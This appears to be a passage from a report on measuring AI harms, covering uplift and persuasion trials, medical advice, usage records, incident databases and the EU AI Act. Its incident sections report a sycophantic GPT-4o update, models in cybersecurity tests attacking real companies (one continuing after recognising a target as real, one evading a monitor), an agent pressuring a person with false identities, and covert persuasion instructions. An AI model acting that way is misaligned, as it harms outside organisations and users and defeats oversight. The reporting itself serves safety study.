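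Novices benefited much more on tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models. The study was also less rigorous than the laboratory trial. It had 57 participants, ten of whom alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order.

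In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a part of the work that required no manual skill. This casts doubt on the view that models supply the knowledge and novices are held back by a lack of manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer made several of those mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. The limits of mid-2025 models may therefore explain much of the trial's result, and a repeat with current models could find more uplift.

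### Persuasion in a survey and in daily use

Someone who uses a model to learn laboratory work wants its help. In persuasion trials, researchers instead use the model to try to change a person's mind, and they measure how far the person's opinion moves.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or a model. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. Another group chatted with a model about something non-political, which showed how much ratings changed without persuasion. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies and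 did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's advantage over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

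The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and had seen what it would have written in their place. The models' main advantage seems to have been volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

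The AI also had an advantage in raising donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence (interval 17 to 26). Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the same charity raised it by 7 pence (interval 2 to 12). Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

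Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people in this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds on the same subject.

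Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). The single open conversation moved it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert argument had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and the open conversation had an effect of 0.36.

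The open conversation had an effect close to that found in the earlier experiments. It moved answers by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, about 12% of the scale's length, while Hackenburg and colleagues' models moved opinions by roughly 13 points out of 100. The covert version had a much smaller effect, partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

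But rarity explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved by 0.36 standard deviations, the group's average would have moved by about 0.18, five times the actual figure. A passing mention in a conversation about something else was evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder would risk losing users.

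Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their result is reassuring about the method they tested, a restrained instruction on one topic. It is weaker evidence about companies that train a model specifically to persuade, or political campaigns that use AI to send their own messages. The interval for covert argument also extends to 3.7 points, and an effect that large could decide a close election.

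### Members of the public with medical questions

Persuasion trials measure intended harm, but a model can also leave people worse off when everyone wants it to help. Medical advice is an obvious area to test for this.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a trial led from the University of Oxford, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they were considering. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever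 they would normally use at home.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using models chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

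The transcripts show why people didn't get the full benefit of the models' knowledge. The models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, because people often left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the necessary information. People also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users had little basis for choosing between them. The models also made errors of their own. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

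Simpler tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the trial. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

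The scenarios were imaginary, so nobody was frightened or in pain, and the models date from 2024. Finding out how people fare with a newer product, such as Health in ChatGPT, requires a trial with that product's users.

### Scores can mislead in both directions

In both the medical trial and the laboratory trial, people got less help from the models than the models' test scores suggested. Even in the computer-based biology study, where uplift was large, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them. A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but a person still has to ask for it, recognise it and act on it.

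A low score on an accuracy test can also make a model look less harmful than it is, because an inaccurate model may still be very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation, true or false, was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

Other harms can't be seen in the model's answers. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran a trial with 2,379 university students. Among classes taking the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, and students participated much less in the course's online activities. The estimate across all courses was smaller and less certain. A tutor could answer every question correctly and still have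 this effect if students relied on it instead of doing the work.

People can also make up for a model's weaknesses. Some users in the medical trial steered the conversation away from a model's mistakes. Similarly, a model that fails one step of a dangerous task could greatly help someone who can already do that step. A low score for the model alone is therefore not an upper bound on the uplift it gives.

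### The limits of trials

Trials are slow, and models change quickly. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, but the results appeared in a journal in February 2026. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the laboratory trial, and participants got access to both. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends using one model version throughout a trial. This makes it clear which model the results apply to, but that model may be out of date by the time they are published.

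Control groups are also becoming harder to maintain. If some of the control group secretly use a model and benefit as much as the treatment group, the measured uplift shrinks by the fraction who do so. If 20% do, a true uplift of 10 points is measured as 8. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted to occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. The problem would be worse in a longer trial among people who use AI every day.

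Researchers cannot ethically let the worst outcomes happen, so they measure something safer and infer the risk of harm from it. Participants in the laboratory trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, which made their work easier than a real attempt. They also had no outside help and could not study at home, which made it harder. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is a useful attempt to connect trial results to real harm, but it is an informed opinion.

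An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If a model enabled one in 100 novices to succeed who would otherwise have failed, a treatment group of 77 would have less than one extra success on average, too few for any statistical test to detect. Among a million users, the same effect would give 10,000 more people a dangerous skill.

Finally, each trial covers one use of a model by one kind of person, and its results may not apply even to a similar use. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors. One found tentative signs that a little practice with a tutor might help struggling middle-school pupils with mathematics, while the other found that a tutor hurt college students' grades. Nobody could run a trial for every use of a chat model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that developers estimate uplift from benchmarks and keep trials for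 the most important scenarios. That is probably the only affordable approach, but in the medical trial, exam scores and simulated patients gave little warning of how real people would do. Benchmark estimates could therefore direct trials to the wrong uses.

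## Usage records and incident reports after release

Researchers choose in advance which use of a model a trial will cover, but after release users decide what to use it for. A company that runs a chat model on its own servers has a record of what people ask, and journalists, users and companies report some of the cases that go wrong. Usage records are good evidence of how common a known kind of request is. Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody had thought to test for, but they rarely show how common those harms are.

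### What people ask ChatGPT

By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly sampled conversations, most of them from before July 2025. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI, but none of them read the messages. Software removed names and other personal details, then a language model assigned each message to one of 24 categories. The model's input also included up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear by itself.

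The team grouped the categories into seven topics. The table shows how the shares of five of them changed.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice | 29% | 29% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Multimedia, such as making images | 2% | 7% |
| Technical help, including programming | 12% | 5% |

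Use grew so fast that a topic's share of messages could fall even as the number of messages about it rose. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work-related messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total, but their number more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day.

With 1.1 million messages, sampling error is tiny. Computer programming made up 4.2% of messages over the whole period, with a margin of about 0.04 percentage points. Mistakes in labelling matter far more. Chatterji and colleagues checked the model's labels against human judgements of conversations from WildChat, the public collection. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods, they used only 149 conversations, and the human judges often disagreed with each other. The usual measure of agreement is kappa:

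κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.46 for topics. If chance alone would produce 20% agreement, that means two judges chose the same topic about 57% of the time. Kappa was only 0.13 for whether the user seemed satisfied.

Chatterji and colleagues report that the model's labels correlated highly with people's. That supports broad comparisons, such as the finding that writing is much more common than programming, but it is less useful for small categories. Games and role play made up 0.4% of messages, so mislabeling four other messages in every thousand as games or role play would double the figure.

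The sample also left out business accounts, banned accounts, deleted conversations, people who were not logged in, people who gave their age as under 18, and anyone who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages. Someone studying harm would particularly want to see what teenagers and banned users had asked. Messages in long conversations were also less likely to be selected, because the team took one message from each conversation, and the weighting they describe corrects for changes in daily volume but not for conversation length.

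### Clio and categories drawn from conversations

Chatterji and colleagues wrote their categories before they sorted the messages. Anthropic's Clio system instead derives categories from the conversations themselves, so it can reveal a use that nobody expected. *Clio* (2024) compares the system to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without revealing who searched. It works in stages, as *CLIOPATRA* (2026) explains:

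1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions into clusters.
3. A language model summarises each cluster. Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations.
4. A language model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, where 1 means that it contains something like a name.

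The original system then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "programming" and work down to a particular kind of bug.

Anthropic's researchers applied Clio to about a million conversations with Claude, the company's chat model. The largest group, just over 10%, was about building web and mobile applications. The researchers also tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it identified the right topic about 94% of the time. Real conversations change subject more often than artificial ones, so Clio may be less accurate on them.

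Clio's privacy protections also limit what it can find. If an analyst runs it on a million conversations and discards clusters smaller than 50, a use that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 20,000 will disappear from the results or merge with a more common use. Many of the most serious misuses are probably rarer than that. Lowering the minimum cluster size would reveal more of them but make individual users easier to identify, and "CLIOPATRA" shows that private information can leak from Clio's summaries even with the existing protections.

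OpenAI's and Anthropic's usage figures are hard to compare. Chatterji and colleagues contrast ChatGPT's 4.2% for programming with an Anthropic study that put it at 33% for Claude, but the Claude figure covers only conversations that might involve work. About a third of the ChatGPT messages were work-related, so programming would make up at most about 13% of those, even if every programming message was for work. The different definitions therefore explain some of the gap, and the rest presumably reflects different users and products. Using either company's records to estimate how people use the other's product would give badly wrong results.

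### Counting messages and counting people

OpenAI now publishes usage data called Signals, produced with methods similar to those of the ChatGPT study. The figures include the share of each month's messages that concern each topic. These shares show how usage is changing, but not how many people a topic affects.

A topic's share of messages can be much smaller than the share of users who ask about it, as health shows. In the ChatGPT study, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages. Tutoring (10.2%) and how-to advice (8.5%) accounted for much of that, leaving roughly 10% for creative ideas and for health, fitness, beauty and self-care combined. Yet the 230 million people a week who asked ChatGPT about health in January 2026 were perhaps a quarter of its users. Someone who asks one health question among fifty other messages barely raises health's share of messages, but is still counted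 among the users who ask about health and may act on the answer.

OpenAI's best-known estimate of this kind concerns people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced changes to the model that the company had made with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. It also estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare. The Australian Psychological Society gives the corresponding numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users:

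800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

Although more than a million people showed signs of suicidal planning, a tester who looked at a week of conversations from 1,000 randomly chosen users would have a 22% chance of finding none of them.

Because the condition is rare, even a small rate of detection errors can distort the estimate. Suppose the true share is 0.05%, and OpenAI's detection software finds all of these people but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would then report about 0.15%, and two thirds of its flags would be false alarms. The software could also undercount, because some people in danger express themselves too indirectly for it to detect. The weekly figures can't be added up to get a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

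OpenAI said its changes reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The number remaining depends on how many there were before. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people had been getting a bad answer each week, the changes would have cut that number from 120,000 to between 24,000 and 42,000.

None of this shows that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many of these people would have had the same thoughts without it, and some may have found help because of its answers. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who did not use it.

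### What usage records leave out

A conversation record does not show what happens after the user stops typing. If someone asks for an email in a bank's name, the record includes the email but does not show whether anyone received it or lost money. The company usually will not find out whether a patient followed the model's advice, ignored it or saw a doctor. The nearest thing to an outcome in Chatterji and colleagues' study is user satisfaction, which they inferred from the user's next message, if there was one.

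Each company also sees only the use of its own service. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help's share of ChatGPT use fell partly because programmers had moved to coding tools that use OpenAI's models outside ChatGPT. People who download an open model and run it on their own computers may leave no record with any company. Criminals have reason to prefer running models this way, so a fall in misuse on one service may only mean that it has moved elsewhere.

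The categories in a usage study can hide harm. The ChatGPT study has categories for translation, cooking and writing fiction, but none for fraud, so a fraudulent email would count as "personal writing or communication", the same category as a wedding invitation. Researchers can add a category once they know about a problem, and Clio can suggest new ones. But a harmful request often looks like a harmless one. For example, a burglar and a landlord might both ask how to open a locked door.

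Outside researchers cannot check most of this, because the companies hold the conversations and have good reasons not to publish them. Chatterji and colleagues released most of their prompts and their labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages, so outsiders can test the labelling. But outsiders still have to trust OpenAI's account of how often each label occurs in private conversations, and OpenAI decides which questions to ask about those conversations.

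### Tessa: a tested chatbot changes after the test

Incident reports start from a harm, so they are useful when usage records have no category for that harm. An early example involved Tessa, a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Tessa began as a task-specific system, designed by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues to help prevent eating disorders by taking users through a fixed programme about body image. Its replies came from lines that people had written, so an expert could read every possible reply.

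The researchers tested this version in a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Worry about weight and shape fell more among women who used Tessa than among women on a waiting list. This was better evidence than most chatbots have, and it came from people like the intended users.

Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried the chatbot and published what it told her. It had recommended losing weight and counting calories, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa offline within days. Cass said its contract allowed the change, while NEDA said nobody had told it about the feature and that it would not have approved the feature.

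The trial's results were still valid for the system it tested, but that system was no longer in use. The scripted version could not give an answer worse than the worst line in its script. The new feature removed that limit, while the name, website and purpose stayed the same. NEDA could have repeated the trial, but a much simpler test would probably have been enough, since Maxwell found the problem by asking the sort of question that a user with an eating disorder might ask.

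### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Before releasing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI ran its usual benchmarks and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave the update to a small share of users to compare their reactions with those of other users. The benchmark results looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model did not cover sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users regardless of the facts, and OpenAI released the update.

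OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which could endanger people with mental health problems. Users quickly posted examples online. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

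OpenAI thought the problem arose partly because it had started to reward answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, which probably weakened the other rewards that had limited flattery. The test with users had the same weakness, because people often like answers that agree with them. Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first.

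This case also suggests caution in using satisfaction to measure safety in usage records. Chatterji and colleagues found that "good" interactions rose from about three times as common as "bad" ones in late 2024 to more than four times as common by July 2025. The ratio was highest, above seven, for self-expression, the topic that includes relationships and personal reflection. Better answers may well explain the rise, but a more flattering model could produce the same figures, so the ratio cannot show whether users are better off.

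### Cybersecurity tests that reached real companies

In 2026, several AI developers found that their models had caused incidents before release, during tests meant to measure how dangerous the models were. Most of the incidents came from exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve hidden information. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but a setup mistake left some of the test machines connected. At least one fictional company also shared its name with a real company's website.

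Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described attacks on three real organisations:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and continued after its written reasoning had identified the company as real.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used information from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
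- An unreleased research model entered an unrelated company's systems, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.

In August Anthropic found a fourth case: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service during a test by Irregular (ABC News, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, 2026). Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), the model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in public files in the other two. It stopped after identifying the companies as real.

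The exercises tested whether the models could break into computers. The incidents are stronger evidence of that ability than the exercises, because the targets were real. The developers had missed how the models would behave if an exercise went wrong. Anthropic acknowledged in September that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the exercise's intended limits. Anthropic had not learned from its checks before release that misbehaviour this severe was possible.

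Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. It began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic identified three incidents within a day. By 30 July it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

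In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and their written reasoning mostly repeated this. By September, the company had revised this view. Its researchers restarted the models from various points in the original runs, with altered evidence. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the internet was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, although it found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they did.

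The same method showed that a single run is weak evidence of how a model behaves. When the researchers restarted Anthropic's research model, it continued the attack in most runs, so its decision to stop the first time, which had looked like a sign that newer models behave better, may have been luck. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google has said it does not regard Gemini's behaviour as misaligned. Gemini stopped, which supports this view, but the results for Anthropic's model are a reason to want repeated runs before relying on that evidence.

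Irregular fixed the faults and added safeguards. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests when it found the first suspicious runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made over the following month, including closer monitoring and stricter requirements for outside testers. Anthropic also built a test that recreates the misconfigured exercise.

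Isolating the models from the internet would have prevented these incidents, but it would not remove every risk of such tests. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and one agent created false identities online to press a person into approving malicious code, ABC News reports. Testers sometimes allow this access to learn what a model could do in realistic conditions.

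### From incidents to rates

A well-documented incident, like a failure found by red-teaming, shows that a harm can occur but not how often it does. Calculating a rate also requires knowing how many times the same harm could have occurred.

The rate of serious incidents in Anthropic's searches depends heavily on which records are included. The first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and six of them, or about one in 23,500, involved attacks on real organisations. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds, including tests unrelated to hacking. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to examine more closely. The company found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Those incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million of the records searched.

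In the recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures measure how often a model acts harmfully once it is in the dangerous situation, while the other two depend mostly on how often the situation arose. Anthropic is cautious about the recreated exercise because it was in fact a simulation, as the models said. None of these figures is the chance that Claude would attack a company while working for an ordinary customer. Ordinary customers use Claude with safeguards that Anthropic had switched off for the tests.

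A search that finds no incidents needs to be interpreted with the same care. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first search had missed the records that contained its fourth incident. Monitoring software can also miss incidents. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on its old records, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning described its environment as simulated.

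### Incident databases and selective reporting

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database relies largely on news stories that members of the public submit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles. Testers can learn from other people's failures by reading these collections. A hospital considering a chatbot, for instance, can read about Tessa and check what its own supplier is allowed to change.

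Counting the entries is much less informative. The expected number of entries for a system is

N × r × s

where N is the number of uses, r is the rate of harm per use, and s is the share of harmful cases that someone notices and makes public. Suppose one chatbot has a billion uses and causes harm once in 10 million, while another has a million uses and causes harm once in 100,000. The first causes 100 cases of harm and the second causes 10. If a tenth of the first chatbot's cases become public and all of the second's do, each will have ten entries, although the second is 100 times as dangerous per use. A rise in entries from one year to the next could likewise come from more use, more harm or more attention from journalists.

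Some harms are much more likely to become public than others. Someone who receives shocking advice can post a screenshot, as Maxwell did, but someone who loses money to a well-written email may never learn that a model wrote it. A person whose judgement slowly worsens after months of flattery may not see any incident to report. Incident databases therefore overrepresent harms that are sudden, visible and easy to blame on AI.

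Companies also choose when to disclose what they know. Sabin reports that Irregular told the relevant developers about the problems in late July. Anthropic published its account that month and Meta followed a week later, but Google confirmed its incidents only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google for staying quiet for months, though the delay was about seven weeks if Google first learned of the incidents from Irregular. Anyone who compared the companies at the start of September would have found several incidents for Anthropic and none of this kind for Google, largely because Anthropic had searched its records and published the results. Legal duties to report can reduce this bias, but only for incidents that a company has noticed.

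Even what counts as one incident is uncertain. Anthropic counted its attack on the company with the familiar name as one incident, though it took four runs. The faults at Irregular affected models from at least three developers, so a database could record one incident for the faulty test setup, one for each developer, or one for each victim.

Classification can be just as difficult. *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, concerns three weaknesses that could have let attackers steal users' data. According to its AI-written summary, security researchers discovered the weaknesses and Google fixed them. But the monitor's explanation of its classification treats the weaknesses as having been exploited to extract data, which could mean either that researchers demonstrated an attack or that criminals stole from users. Anyone counting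 victims has to check the original reports to find out which happened.

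## What laws ask of the evidence and what investigation must supply

Lawmakers can base a rule on a product's purpose, the model inside it, or the consequences of using it. If an employer uses a chat model to sort job applications, a rule about purposes covers the product because it helps decide who gets a job. A rule about models covers it because of the model the developer trained, however the employer uses it. A rule about consequences applies if the product rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

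Each kind of rule calls for different evidence. For a rule about purposes, the employer can test the product on past applications, as the builders of the film-review classifier tested it on held-out reviews. A rule about the model requires evidence about uses that nobody has chosen yet. A rule about consequences requires someone to notice the harm and work out what caused it. The European Union's AI Act now contains all three kinds, but it began with rules about purposes.

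### How the EU came to regulate models

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The briefing *Artificial intelligence act* describes the proposal as focused on specific uses of AI systems and their risks. Management Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that the draft classified systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, in line with existing product-safety law. This approach remains in the Act, and the high-risk uses listed in the Commission's overview, *AI Act*, include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can have a loan.

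A general-purpose model has no single purpose to classify. In November 2021 the Council of the EU (2021), where member states' governments negotiate, circulated a revised text of the Act with a new article on general-purpose systems. Supplying such a system would not by itself have triggered the Act. A company that put the system to a regulated use would have taken on the developer's duties, even though it might have known little about how the developer had trained the model or what else the model could do.

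The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also gives duties to the model's developer. Its definition, quoted by Wang and colleagues, covers a model that "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. Because applying this definition strictly would take a lot of testing, the Commission offered a quicker indicator in guidelines it adopted on 18 July 2025, which DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computing power its training used.

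### A threshold measured in computing power

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities". *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the Act, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve.

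Measuring a model against that standard is difficult, so the Act also contains a shortcut. In the wording on the website of Mishcon de Reya, another law firm, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. It would pass the European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model but would need about 32 times as much computation to reach the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that training a model at that threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

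A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the developer's records, neither of which is possible with a list of abilities. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability, and it becomes a worse guide as training methods improve. If the 44-fold gain in efficiency that Patel and Han's experiments suggest held for the largest models, abilities that took 10²⁵ operations with 2019 methods would have taken about 2 × 10²³ by 2025, far below the threshold. The threshold also ignores the computation used to run a finished model, which can raise the model's scores considerably.

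Wang and colleagues argue that thresholds like this can miss a misinformation bot that needs little computing power and cover a harmless climate model that needs a great deal. The EU's rules avoid the second problem because they cover only models that can do a wide range of tasks. They partly address the first by letting the Commission place a smaller model in the systemic-risk group because of its abilities or impact. The Commission can also change the threshold.

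A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. To succeed, the developer would need something close to an upper bound on what the model can do. The threshold therefore works best for choosing which developers must investigate, since it provides very little information about what they will find.

### The duty to evaluate

Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them. *GPAI models*, an abridged copy of the Act, specifies that this includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, the Act's term for red-teaming. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

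The Act doesn't specify how hard testers must try. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to draw out a model's abilities with the best available methods, and at least as well as realistic misusers could. They also agree to guard against models that deliberately underperform in tests and, in most cases, to bring in independent evaluators. They must submit an initial incident report within two days if a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 15 days if it contributes to serious harm to someone's health.

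Signing the Code is voluntary. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces a provision that lets companies use a code to demonstrate compliance until Europe has a formal technical standard. Companies that use neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate method. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity, so a company that signs and follows the procedure may still have to defend the quality of its tests.

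### What is in force in December 2026

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The table combines its dates with those in the official overview and in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
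| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting CVs | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

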